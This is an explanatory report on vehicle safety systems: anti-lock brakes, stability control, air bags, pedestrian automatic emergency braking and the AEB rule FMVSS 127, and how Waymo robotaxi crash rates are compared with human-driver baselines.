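Light trucks (pickups, sport utility vehicles and vans) provide some evidence for the steering explanation. Many first got ABS on only the rear wheels, then on all four some years later. With rear-wheel ABS, the front wheels can still lock, so the driver can't steer during a panic stop. Kahane and Dang found that fatal run-off-road crashes fell by 4% when light trucks got rear-wheel ABS, which was not statistically significant, then rose by 10% when the trucks moved to four-wheel ABS. Four-wheel ABS compared unfavourably with rear-wheel ABS for every type of fatal run-off-road crash they examined, both on all roads and on slippery ones. Those categories overlap,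 which weakens the evidence, but the pattern is what one would expect if the ability to steer were the problem.

The kind of crash that increased most, in which the side of the car hits something like a tree, also fits this explanation, because the car was probably sliding sideways beforehand. ABS prevents spins caused by locked rear wheels, but not those caused by steering. Kahane and Dang suggest that on a wet road, where hard braking already uses up much of the tyres' grip, even moderate steering may be enough to start a slide. This seems the most plausible explanation, although nobody has shown that it happened in the actual crashes.

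### Riskier driving

Drivers who trust their brakes may go faster or follow more closely, a response known as *risk compensation*. The best-known evidence comes from Aschenbrenner and Biehl's study of a Munich taxi fleet in the 1980s. Over three years, taxis with ABS had about the same crash rate as otherwise identical taxis without it. Observers who rode as passengers, without knowing which brakes a taxi had, found that drivers with ABS took bends more sharply and kept to their lane less accurately. In Norway, Sagberg and colleagues (1997) found that taxis with ABS left shorter gaps to the vehicle ahead in ordinary traffic.

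NHTSA looked for the same behaviour in ordinary drivers. Mazzae and colleagues set up a laser speed gun and a video camera beside several Ohio highways, in wet and dry weather, and used licence plates to find out which cars had ABS. Cars with ABS were not significantly faster, but they were slightly faster on average at every site, so the study doesn't rule out a small effect.

In a second experiment, Mazzae, Garrott and colleagues (2002) lent people six cars fitted with recording equipment (*NHTSA Light Vehicle Antilock Brake System Research Program Task 7.2*). Each driver had a car for two months, with ABS on for one month and off for the other. ABS made no significant difference to speed, acceleration, steering, following distance or lane changes. The equipment did detect the expected differences between drivers of different ages, so it was sensitive enough to pick up at least some differences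 in behaviour.

Both sets of findings may be right. Taxi drivers spend all day in the same kind of car, often in a hurry, and have plenty of chances to learn what its brakes can do. Ordinary drivers may hardly ever feel ABS activate, and those who don't know their car has it can hardly take advantage of it. A month may also be too short for a habit to change. But most of the vehicles in the crash statistics were private cars, so NHTSA's studies are more relevant to explaining those statistics.

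Kahane also objected that risk compensation should increase collisions with other vehicles as much as run-off-road crashes. This objection is less convincing, because ABS can help a driver who follows too closely to stop in time but does much less for one who takes a bend too fast. Drivers could therefore have taken more risks in both situations, with a noticeable increase only in run-off-road crashes. But the risk compensation explanation lacks direct evidence that ordinary drivers took those extra risks.

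### Drinking drivers

In 2002, Harless and Hoffer proposed that the problem was largely confined to people who had been drinking. According to Kahane and Dang's summary of their results, from 1993 to 1995 drinking drivers of cars with ABS were in 64% more fatal crashes than expected, while other drivers were in 11% fewer. The increase disappeared in 1996 to 1998, even among drinking drivers. Harless and Hoffer thought these drivers had been especially slow to learn how to use the new brakes.

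The longer dataset seemed to support them, but mostly because of a drop in the number of crashes in one control group. When Kahane and Dang gave drinking and non-drinking drivers separate control groups, fatal run-off-road crashes rose by 54% among the drinkers and fell by 1% among the rest. But drinking drivers are usually at fault in their crashes, so few of them end up in a control group. There were 272 control crashes for drinkers in the cars with little ABS and only 205 in the cars with a lot of it. Taken literally, this drop would mean that people drank much less once their car had ABS, so it was probably due to chance.

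Using one control group for everybody removes the problem if about the same share of people drink and drive in both sets of cars, which is reasonable to assume because the cars were the same models in the same years. The increases were then 9% for drinkers and 2% for the others, a difference that chance could explain. On slippery roads, where ABS activates more often, the increases were 26% for drinkers and 23% for the others. Drinking may have contributed to the large increase in the early 1990s, but it doesn't explain the lasting increase.

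After 15 years of work, Kahane and Dang wrote that they were "still unable to provide a convincing explanation" for the increase. They were confident it was real and thought drivers' unfamiliarity with ABS probably accounted for part of it.

### How stability control changed the result

ABS works only once the driver brakes, but electronic stability control (ESC) can act before that. Its sensors measure the speed of each wheel, the angle of the steering wheel, the car's sideways acceleration and how fast the car is rotating. A computer compares the direction in which the driver is steering with the car's actual movement. If the tail starts to slide to the right, so that the car rotates anticlockwise, the system briefly brakes the right front wheel, which pulls the car back the other way, and it can also cut engine power. Slides like this often end with the side of the car hitting a tree.

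*Statistical Analysis of the Effectiveness of Electronic Stability Control (ESC) Systems* (Dang, 2007) used the control-group method to estimate that ESC cut fatal run-off-road crashes by 36% in cars and 70% in light trucks, and fatal rollovers by 70% in cars and 88% in light trucks. Fatal crashes of all types fell by 28% in light trucks and 14% in cars, but the reduction for cars was not statistically significant. Most vehicles with ESC at that time were luxury models, so the results might not have held for cheaper ones. In 2011 NHTSA repeated the analysis with more years of data and estimated that ESC reduced all fatal crashes by 23% for cars and 20% for light trucks.

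ESC's 36% reduction in fatal run-off-road crashes for cars is relative to similar cars that already had ABS. To compare cars that have both systems with cars that have neither, Kahane and Dang multiplied the two effects and got a 30% reduction across all roads (1.09 × 0.64 = 0.70). If ESC were as effective on slippery roads as it is overall, the reduction there would be only 14% (1.34 × 0.64 = 0.86). But ESC may be more effective on slippery roads. Dang cites a Swedish study in which it reduced serious and fatal loss-of-control crashes by 56% on wet roads and 49% on ice and snow.

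Congress told NHTSA in 2005 to write a rule on stability technology. The agency issued it in 2007, requiring electronic stability control (ESC) on all new cars and light trucks from September 2011. The rule didn't require ABS by name, but ESC relies on the same hardware, and every ESC system then on the market included ABS. In the 2005 model year, about 40% of new cars were still sold without ABS.

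## Air bags and pedestrian emergency braking: benefits that depended on who and when

Anti-lock brakes seem to have caused some fatal crashes, but nobody could identify a particular driver who would have lived without them. Investigators could identify the people killed by the front air bags of the 1990s, most of whom were children. Automatic emergency braking (AEB), which detects an imminent collision and brakes without the driver, has had a milder problem. It prevents about a quarter of crashes with pedestrians, but it has shown no measurable benefit on unlit roads at night, where over a third of fatal pedestrian crashes happen.

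### A bag for an unbelted man

An air bag has to fill before the person reaches it. The American safety standard made this difficult by requiring carmakers to protect an unbelted dummy the size of an average man in a 30 mph crash into a rigid barrier. Regulators settled on air bags and similar devices in 1984, when most Americans didn't wear seat belts. An unbelted man keeps moving at close to 30 mph while the car stops around him, so the bag had to be large and inflate in about a twentieth of a second.

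An air bag bursts out of its cover with enough force to break the neck of someone who is against the dashboard or steering wheel. Someone sitting well back reaches the bag only after it has filled. A rear-facing infant seat in the front puts the baby's head right next to the dashboard, and an older child without a belt slides forward when the driver brakes before the impact. Short drivers sit close to the wheel to reach the pedals, and *Air Bag Crash*, a paper on NHTSA's crash investigations, treats women of about 157 cm or less as a separate group.

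These people could die in crashes they would otherwise have survived. NHTSA's investigators attributed a death to an air bag only if the crash was minor to moderate in severity. This excluded severe crashes, in which it would be hard to tell what had killed the person.

In November 1996 NHTSA wrote that it faced "a serious dilemma". It estimated that air bags had saved 1,500 drivers and 164 passengers. But its investigators had identified 31 crashes in which the passenger bag killed a child, or about one such crash for every five passengers saved.

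The numbers grew as more cars got air bags. These are NHTSA's totals as of April 2005, counting only confirmed deaths:

| Seat | Lives saved | Of these, not wearing a belt | People killed by the bag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver | 13,858 | 9,978 | 84 |
| Front passenger | 3,272 | 2,356 | 172 |
| Both | 17,130 | 12,334 | 256 |

Air bags had saved about 165 drivers for each driver they killed, but only 19 passengers for each passenger they killed. Of the 172 passengers killed, 160 were children, including 23 infants in rear-facing seats. Of the people saved, 72% had not been wearing a seat belt. Air bags saved far more people than they killed, but much of the benefit went to unbelted adults, while most of the people killed were children.

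The two counts also rest on different kinds of evidence. The number of lives saved is a statistical estimate, and nobody knows which drivers were saved. The count of deaths comes from individual crashes, where investigators recorded where the victim was sitting and whether a child seat was involved. NHTSA's *Special Crash Investigations* (2010) presents these investigations as a model for correcting other faults.

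### Weaker bags, then bags that adapt

The quickest measures kept people away from the air bag. In 1996 NHTSA ordered more prominent warning labels, and safety campaigns told parents to put children in the back seat. Carmakers could already fit an off-switch for the passenger bag in vehicles without a usable back seat. From 1998, owners of other vehicles could apply for a switch if, for example, a driver couldn't sit at least 10 inches from the steering wheel. These measures relied on people to read the labels and set the switch correctly for whoever was in the seat.

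In 1997 NHTSA made it easier to weaken air bags by letting carmakers replace the barrier crash test for unbelted dummies with a less demanding sled test. For the 1998 and 1999 model years, carmakers used less propellant, made bags smaller or moved them further from the occupant. Some added tethers to limit how far the bag reached. NHTSA later compared crashes through 2004 and found that the redesigned bags had kept their life-saving benefit for adults, despite concern that a weaker bag might not stop a heavy unbelted man.

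The advanced air bag rule of May 2000 required carmakers to test with dummies representing the people at risk (a one-year-old, a three-year-old, a six-year-old and a small woman) as well as an average man. For the child dummies, a car could either detect the child and switch the bag off or inflate it gently enough to avoid serious injury at close range. The rule also restored the barrier test for unbelted adults, at up to 25 mph instead of 30. It took effect in stages between September 2003 and September 2006.

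Child deaths had mostly fallen before then. NHTSA confirmed that air bags killed 21 children in 1999, 9 in 2000 and 15 in 2001. By mid-2007 it had confirmed 5 for 2003, when the first cars had to comply. More cars had passenger bags each year, so the risk per car must have fallen faster than the number of deaths. Most of the early improvement therefore came from weaker bags and from children moving to the back seat, though these counts can't separate the two.

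Counts for the latest years tend to rise as investigators obtain medical records. In April 2005 NHTSA had confirmed one child death for 2004 and had nine unresolved cases. Two years later it had confirmed seven deaths for that year.

Air bags continued to save adults. NHTSA estimated that they had saved 28,244 lives by January 2009, and that front air bags saved 2,790 people in 2017.

### Emergency braking for pedestrians

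*Effects of automatic emergency braking systems on pedestrian crash risk* (Cicchino, 2022) compared cars of the same model with and without pedestrian automatic emergency braking (AEB). Cicchino works for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers. The cars came from 12 makes and model years 2017 to 2020, and pedestrian AEB was optional on all of them. Police in 18 US states had recorded 1,483 pedestrian crashes involving these cars.

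She first calculated crashes per insured vehicle year (one car insured for one year). Cars with AEB had 42% fewer pedestrian crashes than cars without it, at 24.0 versus 41.6 per 100,000 insured vehicle years. After she adjusted for the car model, the driver's age and sex, the state, the year and the headlights, the reduction was 27%. The rest of the gap came from which cars had AEB and who drove them.

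Insurance records don't show how much a car travels in the dark, so this method can't split the results by light. For that, Cicchino used a control group, as the anti-lock brake studies had. She compared 646 pedestrian crashes with 32,050 cases in which another vehicle hit one of the cars from behind. The overall reduction was 25%, close to the first estimate. These are the results by condition:

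| Condition | Change in odds of a pedestrian crash with AEB | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Daylight | −32% | −49% to −9% |
| Dawn, dusk, or dark with street lighting | −33% | −56% to +1% |
| Dark without street lighting | +32% | −25% to +133% |
| Speed limit 25 mph or less | −32% | −55% to +2% |
| Speed limit 30–35 mph | −34% | −54% to −5% |
| Speed limit 40–45 mph | −22% | −45% to +19% |
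| Speed limit 50 mph or more | +32% | −30% to +150% |
| Car not turning | −34% | −49% to −13% |
| Car turning | +10% | −29% to +68% |

The increases are not evidence that AEB causes crashes. Only about 70 of the 646 crashes happened in the dark without street lighting, and the interval for the effect on those crashes runs from a useful reduction to more than a doubling. However, the results differed significantly between unlit roads and daylight, and between turning cars and other cars. The evidence about speed is weaker, because the result for limits of 50 mph or more didn't differ significantly from that for any lower limit.

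Carmakers often sold AEB together with automatic high beams, which Cicchino points out could have exaggerated the benefit of AEB on lit roads at night. The high beams can't explain the benefit in daylight, and they evidently weren't enough to produce one on unlit roads.

Some of the weakness was probably deliberate. When a driver is turning the wheel, the system can't easily predict whether the driver will avoid the pedestrian anyway. Needless braking annoys drivers and may lead them to switch AEB off, so carmakers may have chosen to disable it in turns. According to many owner's manuals, the system also doesn't activate at higher speeds.

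### Why the average overstates the lives saved

AEB was weakest where pedestrians are most likely to die. Dark, unlit roads accounted for 14% of American pedestrian crashes in 2020 but 36% of fatal ones, according to IIHS and HLDI's *Petition for Rulemaking* (2022). Suppose AEB prevents 33% of pedestrian crashes elsewhere, fatal or not, and none on those roads. Then:

all pedestrian crashes: 0.86 × 33% = 28% fewer

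fatal pedestrian crashes: 0.64 × 33% = 21% fewer

If AEB also does nothing where the speed limit is 50 mph or more, the second figure would be a reduction of only about 17%. In 2019, 48% of pedestrian deaths happened either in unlit darkness or on such roads.

Cicchino's data included too few deaths to measure the effect on deaths directly. For serious and fatal injuries combined, her two methods gave reductions of 21% and 3%, neither statistically significant. Amin, Kullgren and Tingvall (2025), in *Effects of automatic emergency braking systems to reduce risk of crash*, also found that the benefit varied with lighting, and judged it too small to protect people at today's speed limits.

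Track tests confirmed the problem with darkness. IIHS's *Pedestrian crash avoidance systems cut crashes* (2022) describes tests of eight small SUVs on a covered track with no lighting. Most did worse than in daylight, especially with low beams. A Volkswagen Taos that used only radar did as well in the dark as in daylight, but it was the worst of the eight by day. A Toyota C-HR with a camera and radar did best with low beams, even when it had poor headlights, so the technology of the time could perform well at night.

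Daytime ratings did not show these differences. When IIHS began rating cars at night, 19 of 23 models had one of its top two daytime ratings, but four of the 23 earned no credit in the new test, according to IIHS's *Few vehicles excel in new nighttime test of pedestrian autobrake*. Cars have since improved, avoiding none of the night-time collisions in 2019 and 60% in 2025 in tests by AAA, the American motoring association, according to AASHTO Journal's *AAA*.

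### Clothing that people see and cars miss

Road workers wear reflective strips so that drivers notice them at night. Strips on the wrists, ankles and other joints work especially well because people quickly recognise the pattern of a moving body. In *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, Kidd and Spivey (2025) tested whether such clothing also helped AEB.

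IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025) describes tests in which three 2023 SUVs were driven at 25 mph towards an adult dummy moving across a crosswalk. The dummy wore black, white, black with a reflective jacket, or black with reflective strips on the limbs and joints. The crosswalk was unlit or lit to 10 lux or the 20 lux that federal guidance recommends. The figures below are average reductions in speed with low beams, so anything below 100% means the car hit the dummy at least once.

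| Car and lighting | Black | Reflective jacket | Reflective strips | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda CR-V, none | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Honda CR-V, 20 lux | 39% | 0% | 0% | 62% |
| Mazda CX-5, none | 30% | 53% | 0% | 38% |
| Mazda CX-5, 20 lux | 84% | 62% | 0% | 32% |
| Subaru Forester, none | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Subaru Forester, 20 lux | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The Honda and the Mazda did not slow for a dummy wearing the strips at any crosswalk light level tested, though at 20 lux the Mazda cut its speed by 84% when the dummy wore plain black. The Subaru hit the dummy in only one of its 53 runs, when the dummy wore strips at 10 lux.

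Kidd and Spivey don't know why the other two failed. They suggest that the software may interpret strips on dark clothing as separate segments rather than a whole person. This resembles the system Koopman and Widen imagined, which can't recognise a construction worker in yellow, but this failure actually happened, on a track. The study covered only three models, though, with at most three runs per car in each combination of conditions. It also didn't use real work clothing, which usually has the strips on bright orange or yellow fabric. AAA did test the high-visibility clothing that roadside assistance crews wear, and its effect ranged from better avoidance to a complete loss of detection.

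Kidd said that governments should keep recommending reflective clothing, according to Streetsblog USA's *Alarming report shows that two auto braking systems can't see people* (2025). AEB is a backup, and a driver who sees reflective strips in time will brake without it, so pedestrians shouldn't conclude that they are safer in black.

### A separate test for darkness

IIHS and HLDI asked NHTSA in 2022 to require pedestrian AEB that works in all light conditions. In May 2024, NHTSA issued such a rule, Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard (FMVSS) 127, which covers new cars and light trucks up to 10,000 pounds. According to Hogan Lovells' *NHTSA announces final rule on automatic emergency braking*, AEB must operate for pedestrians at speeds from 6.2 to 45.4 mph, and the pedestrian tests take place in both daylight and darkness. The law firm Bowman and Brooke says the car must avoid the dummy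 in both, so good daytime results can't offset a failure at night. NHTSA expected the whole rule, which also covers collisions with other vehicles, to save at least 362 lives a year.

The rule requires much more than carmakers had promised. In 2016, twenty of them agreed to put AEB on at least 95% of their vehicles, and they met the last deadline in 2026. But IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) explains that a system could qualify by slowing the car by 10 mph in one of two low-speed tests for collisions with other vehicles. The pledge didn't require systems to detect pedestrians.

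Carmakers asked NHTSA to review FMVSS 127, but the agency left the rule largely unchanged, and their main trade group then sued in January 2025 (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026, *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*). The court put the case on hold the following month while the new administration reviewed the rule.

Most manufacturers must comply by 1 September 2029. On 24 November 2026, NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* proposed moving that date to 1 September 2031. Despite the title, the extension is still a proposal, with 60 days for public comment. NHTSA cites preliminary tests in which 2025 models had trouble consistently avoiding collisions at high speed and in low light. It has also asked for evidence on how often AEB brakes for no reason and how dangerous that is.

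NHTSA argues that the delay prevents a premature rollout of technology that can't yet meet the standard. This argument is weak for night-time performance, because the agency also says that AEB is already standard on almost all new light vehicles, so the delay lets carmakers sell systems that work poorly in the dark for two more years. The concern about false braking is stronger, since a system tuned to react to every faint shape at night could cause rear-end crashes. *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026) quotes the campaign group Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, which called the delay unnecessary and dangerous.

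### Redesigning the device and extending the test

Air bags and AEB need different remedies because they fail in different ways. An air bag could kill a child who would have lived without it, so switching it off protected that child immediately. When AEB misses a pedestrian in the dark, the pedestrian depends on the driver, as they would without AEB. Switching it off therefore doesn't help, and the only useful remedy is to make it work at night. A driver who relies on AEB may be less attentive, but Cicchino's results are too imprecise to show this.

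The possible downsides of fixing each system also fall on different people. Weakening air bags to protect children might have left unbelted adults with less protection, and NHTSA had to check that it hadn't. Better braking at night may raise the price of a car or produce more false alarms for its driver, but it doesn't require worse braking by day.

Adding child dummies or darkness to a test helps only with the failures that the test includes. The Honda CR-V had earned the second-highest rating in IIHS's night test, with dummies in black shirts and blue trousers, before it hit the dummy in 84% of the clothing trials. Kidd and Spivey suspect that standardised dummies encourage software that recognises little else, and recommend varying the clothes. Similarly, FMVSS 127 doesn't require AEB to brake for pedestrians at speeds above about 45 mph, although more than a quarter of the pedestrians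 killed in 2019 could have been on roads with higher limits.

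## How driverless cars are compared with human drivers

Cicchino could measure the effect of emergency braking by comparing cars of the same model with and without it. Robotaxis have no equivalent model without the automation, so researchers have to estimate how often human drivers would have crashed over the same miles. This estimate, the *human baseline*, can greatly change the result. In San Francisco, Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, while an independent study by IIHS found 35% fewer crashes. Both figures can be right because they cover different crashes and compare Waymo with drivers in different places.

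### Building the baseline

Waymo counts *rider-only miles*, which are miles driven with no human driver in the vehicle, and often with no passenger either. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), a journal paper by Waymo researchers, covers 56.7 million of these miles, and Waymo has since applied the same method to a much larger total. The robotaxi crash data come from reports that NHTSA has required companies to file since 2021. The crash data for human drivers come from police records, and their mileage comes from official traffic estimates.

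The records for driverless cars and human drivers have to count the same kind of event. Until June 2025, companies had to report any contact that caused or allegedly caused damage, however slight. In 41% of Waymo's reported collisions with vehicles or objects, the impact changed each vehicle's speed by less than 1 mph. People seldom report such bumps to the police, so counting every contact would make human drivers look much safer than they are. NHTSA has since raised the damage threshold to $1,000, but the threshold doesn't apply when the company's car hit the other vehicle. Waymo therefore concentrates on crashes in which someone reported an injury, an air bag inflated, or someone was seriously hurt or killed.

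Towing would be a poor measure of crash severity, because operators tow an automated car that can't resume driving by itself even when the damage is minor. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, a study of federal reports on automated driving systems (ADS), Jang (2026) counted 791 crashes in which only the automated car needed a tow and 159 in which the other vehicle did.

NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police. Waymo corrects for this by raising the human injury-crash rate by 47% (1 / 0.68 = 1.47). The estimate is national, and the true share may vary between cities. Without the correction, the latest reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%, instead of 82%. Waymo makes no such correction for serious-injury or air bag crashes, which probably makes human drivers look slightly safer than they are.

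It also matters whether one counts crashes or crashed vehicles. Suppose two people each drive 100 miles and then hit each other:

crashes: 1 / 200 miles = 0.5 per 100 miles

crashed vehicles: 2 / 200 miles = 1 per 100 miles

Suppose two people each drive 100 miles and then hit each other. Together they have had one crash in 200 miles, or 0.5 per 100 miles. If a robotaxi drives 100 miles and hits a car from outside its fleet, the company records one crash in 100 miles, because it doesn't know how far the other car had driven. The robotaxi then looks twice as dangerous as a human driver, although it crashed exactly as often as each of the two people did. Its rate should instead be compared with the number of crashed vehicles per 100 miles, which is 1 for the two people. In police records the error is slightly smaller, because some crashes involve only one vehicle. In 2022 Americans had 1.9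 police-reported crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles.

Location matters too. Waymo uses crashes of passenger vehicles in the counties where its cars operate, and leaves out freeways. Even within a county, a taxi service does more of its driving in dense districts, where crash rates are higher. Waymo therefore divides each city into cells of about half a square mile and weights the human rate in each cell by how much its own cars drive there:

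human baseline = sum over cells of (share of Waymo's miles × human crash rate)

Goodall reweighted Tesla's figures in a similar way, using types of road instead of small areas. Waymo (2025) reports that in data through July 2024, reweighting by small area raised the human rate for injury crashes by 29%, from 2.97 to 3.84 per million miles, and the rate for air bag crashes by 18%. The change made Waymo look better, but the old baseline was too low for a fleet that drove mostly in busier districts. Waymo made the change after researchers and members of the public asked how its unusual mix of streets affected the results. In the same update, it began counting crashes with injuries of unknown severity, which made its own record slightly worse. Waymo publishes the crashes and miles for each cell, so outsiders can repeat the calculation.

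### Two sets of results

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million rider-only miles in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. They had 82% fewer injury crashes than the human baseline (about 180 instead of 1,020), 82% fewer crashes in which an air bag inflated, and 95% fewer serious-injury crashes (about 3 instead of 58). These counts include crashes that were entirely another driver's fault. Waymo doesn't compare deaths separately, because even this distance is too short for a statistical test.

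Carol Flannagan, a University of Michigan researcher quoted in Waymo (2026), said the consistency across cities in the previous update strengthens the conclusions. But according to Quartz, critics want more evaluations from outside Waymo and its partners.

Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) carried out such an evaluation for IIHS in *Rise of the machines*. They began with 1,692 federal reports from July 2021 to December 2024. Removing duplicates left 977 incidents. They then excluded any that weren't crashes, didn't happen on public roads or didn't involve active automation, which left 736 they could assess.

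Waymo had added unreported crashes to the human total. The IIHS researchers instead removed robotaxi crashes that people wouldn't normally report. They read each company's description of the crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police, ignoring the cost of damaged sensors. The answer was "yes" or "maybe" for 22% of the crashes, and the researchers counted the "maybe" crashes too, to be cautious. This left 64 crashes of driverless Waymo cars in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles. The rate for human drivers was 4.06 per million miles, so Waymo's was 68% lower.

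The table compares the two sources. The rates in Waymo's data are injury crashes per million miles, and the IIHS injury figures include fatal crashes.

| City | Waymo's rate | Human baseline | Difference in injury crashes, Waymo data | Difference in injury crashes, IIHS | Difference in all police-reportable crashes, IIHS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | −71% | −82% | −76% |
| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | −90% | −76% | −35% |
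| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | −65% | −78% | −71% |
| Austin | 0.52 | 3.25 | −84% | no Waymo crashes | +3% |
| Atlanta | 0.81 | 6.44 | −87% | not studied | not studied |
| All | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% | −81% | −68% |

The two sources nearly agree on injury crashes overall, even though they cover different years and handle unreported crashes differently. The Austin increase means little because it comes from two Waymo crashes in about half a million miles.

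IIHS didn't reweight the human rate to match where Waymo drives. Weighting each city's human rate by Waymo's miles there lowers the human average only from 4.06 to 3.84 and the reduction from 68% to 67%. But the mix of streets within a city can affect the comparison a lot.

The IIHS analysis is independent, but its data are less so, because only Waymo knows how far its cars have driven and companies write their own crash descriptions. Companies do have a strong reason to report crashes, since NHTSA can take action against them if they don't.

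### Why San Francisco gives 90% and 35%

Much of the gap comes from which crashes are included. Waymo's 90% reduction is for injury crashes, while the 35% from IIHS also includes crashes that only damaged property. For injury crashes alone, the reduction in IIHS's figures is 76%.

The police seem to record relatively few minor crashes around San Francisco. Waymo says in its data notes that California's records systematically miss property-damage crashes. In the IIHS figures, 53% of human drivers' recorded crashes in the San Francisco area involved an injury, compared with 29% in Phoenix, which is consistent with Waymo's claim. Part of this difference may come from the reporting threshold, which was $300 of damage in Arizona and $1,000 in California. The missing crashes make human drivers look safer, but they don't lower Waymo's total, because the IIHS researchers assessed its crashes from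 the company's reports. If injury crashes made up the same share of human crashes in San Francisco as in Phoenix, Waymo's crash reduction in San Francisco would be about 64% instead of 35%.

The rest of the gap comes mostly from different human baselines. The IIHS baseline covers the whole San Francisco urban area, including Oakland and other surrounding places, whereas Waymo's cars at the time drove roughly within the city. The human injury-crash rate is 1.28 per million miles in the IIHS data and 6.71 in Waymo's. Correcting the IIHS rate for unreported crashes raises it to only 1.88.

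The same correction brings the two baselines close together in Phoenix, where the IIHS rate becomes 1.99 against Waymo's 1.95, and in Los Angeles, where it becomes 2.57 against 2.49. San Francisco is therefore an exception, probably because its dense centre is so different from the rest of the region. Teoh and colleagues defend the wider area as a reasonable comparison, since people drive throughout it. But the local baseline is better for estimating what human drivers would have done on Waymo's routes, so the 90% figure is probably closer to the truth than the 35%.

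### Which human drivers?

Both baselines include drunk, tired and distracted drivers, so they are appropriate for estimating what would happen if robotaxis replaced a typical sample of today's driving. They don't show whether a robotaxi drives as well as a careful person. Teoh and colleagues consider both questions legitimate, and warn that a crash rate below the human average doesn't by itself make a driverless car "safe".

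Waymo judges how well its software avoids collisions by comparing it with a model of a driver who is sober and already looking at the danger when it develops. It calls this model NIEON, for "non-impaired with eyes on the conflict". Waymo can't calculate a crash rate for real drivers of this kind, because most people are in that state only some of the time and no records show how many miles they drive in it.

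A rough calculation with invented numbers shows how much impaired or inattentive driving could affect the comparison. If it made up 10% of human miles and caused half of all injury crashes, the remaining human driving would have 56% of the average injury crash rate (0.5 / 0.9). Waymo, at 18% of the average rate, would still have 68% fewer injury crashes per mile than that remaining group. Its advantage would disappear if the 10% of miles caused about 84% of injury crashes.

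Driverless cars can also be compared with people driving new cars, which have better safety equipment than the average car. A study by Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re examined liability claims over 25.3 million miles. Waymo had 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than drivers in general. Compared with drivers of cars from model years 2018 to 2021, the reductions were 86% and 90%. The newer cars had roughly 15% to 20% fewer claims than average, so vehicle age explains little of the difference between Waymo and drivers in general. Liability claims also depend partly on who was responsible, so the study provides some evidence about fault, which the crash counts don't measure.

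Human taxi and ride-hail drivers might be the closest match for robotaxis, because they make the same kinds of trip. Waymo says there are no public data on these drivers' crashes and mileage that cover a wide range of outcomes. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) compared robotaxis with human Uber drivers in San Francisco, but at that time Waymo had reported only about a million driverless miles to the state regulator, far too few to compare serious injuries.

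### Empty cars and rear-end crashes

A human-driven car always has at least one person in it who could be hurt. Teoh and colleagues found that 31 of the 64 Waymo cars in their study were empty when they crashed. Of the crashes involving empty cars, 81% caused only property damage, compared with 55% of those involving occupied cars.

Jang estimated how much empty cars affect the comparison across all companies. Someone was injured in 28% of the driverless cars' crashes in the study, compared with 66% of the human drivers' crashes. The figure for occupied driverless cars was 44%, so empty cars account for about 42% of the difference in injury rates. These rates measure how often a crash injures someone and don't measure how often the cars crash.

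Waymo replies that its injury figures include people outside its cars, such as pedestrians and the occupants of other vehicles. It adds that air bags inflate whether or not anyone is in the car, and that air bag crashes fell by 82%, the same as injury crashes. The air bag comparison is more convincing because it removes the problem, while with the first point Waymo only argues that the problem is small.

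Based on the IIHS data, Waymo's reduction in injury crashes would have been about 74% instead of 81% if its empty cars' crashes had caused injuries as often as its occupied cars' crashes did. This figure is approximate because it treats crashes of unknown severity as injury crashes, and because empty cars may drive on different routes and at different times.

It is also a real benefit when a crash injures nobody because the car was empty. But empty cars add traffic, which Teoh and colleagues note could reduce or even reverse the benefit. Reversing it would take a lot of extra traffic, because at 18% of the human injury-crash rate, robotaxis would have to drive more than five times the miles they replaced to be in as many injury crashes.

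A robotaxi that brakes abruptly might be hit from behind, and the crash would usually look like the other driver's fault even if the robotaxi's behaviour had contributed to it. In Jang's data on more serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars ran into another vehicle about 12 times for every 100 times another vehicle ran into them. For human drivers the two numbers are equal, since a two-car rear-end crash has one car in each role. Jang notes that the ratio could be low partly because driverless cars are hit unusually often.

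At the human crash rate per mile, Waymo's cars in the IIHS study would have hit the back of another vehicle about 22 times in two-vehicle crashes, and been hit from behind about as often. Instead, they hit another vehicle from behind twice and were hit from behind 13 times. The 40% reduction in being hit is not quite statistically significant, but the data make a large increase unlikely. Waymo's comparison also includes crashes in which its cars were hit from behind, regardless of fault. Its reduction in injury crashes was smallest for rear-end collisions, at 48%.

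The count of two may be slightly low, because the IIHS researchers relied on the companies' descriptions to decide which car hit which. When Jang had a language model do the same task, it identified only 7 of the 26 crashes in which the recorded points of contact indicated that the automated car had hit the other vehicle. Jang's 12-to-100 ratio avoids this problem because it is based on the points of contact.

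### What the baseline leaves out

Waymo's comparison leaves out the time of day, as well as freeways and snow. Crash rates are generally higher late at night, but the human mileage data are annual averages, so Waymo can't match them to the hours when its cars drive. In the IIHS study, 41% of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% of human drivers' crashes. If Waymo does a larger share of its driving at night than people do, the human baseline is too low and the comparison understates Waymo's advantage. The same figures could also mean that Waymo's cars perform worse in the dark than in daylight. Distinguishing between these explanations would require mileage data by hour.

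Nearly half of Waymo's crashes in the IIHS study were on roads with speed limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes, although the limit was unknown for almost a quarter of the human ones. Waymo reweights by area, which doesn't distinguish a fast main road from a quiet side street in the same area. If its cars drive more on slower streets than human drivers do, this could explain some of the reduction in serious injuries.

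The results also combine every version of Waymo's software since 2020. Most of the miles are recent because the fleet has grown quickly, but a new fault could still take a long time to affect the total. Waymo says splitting the miles by software version would leave less data for each comparison, and that it tests each new version separately before release.

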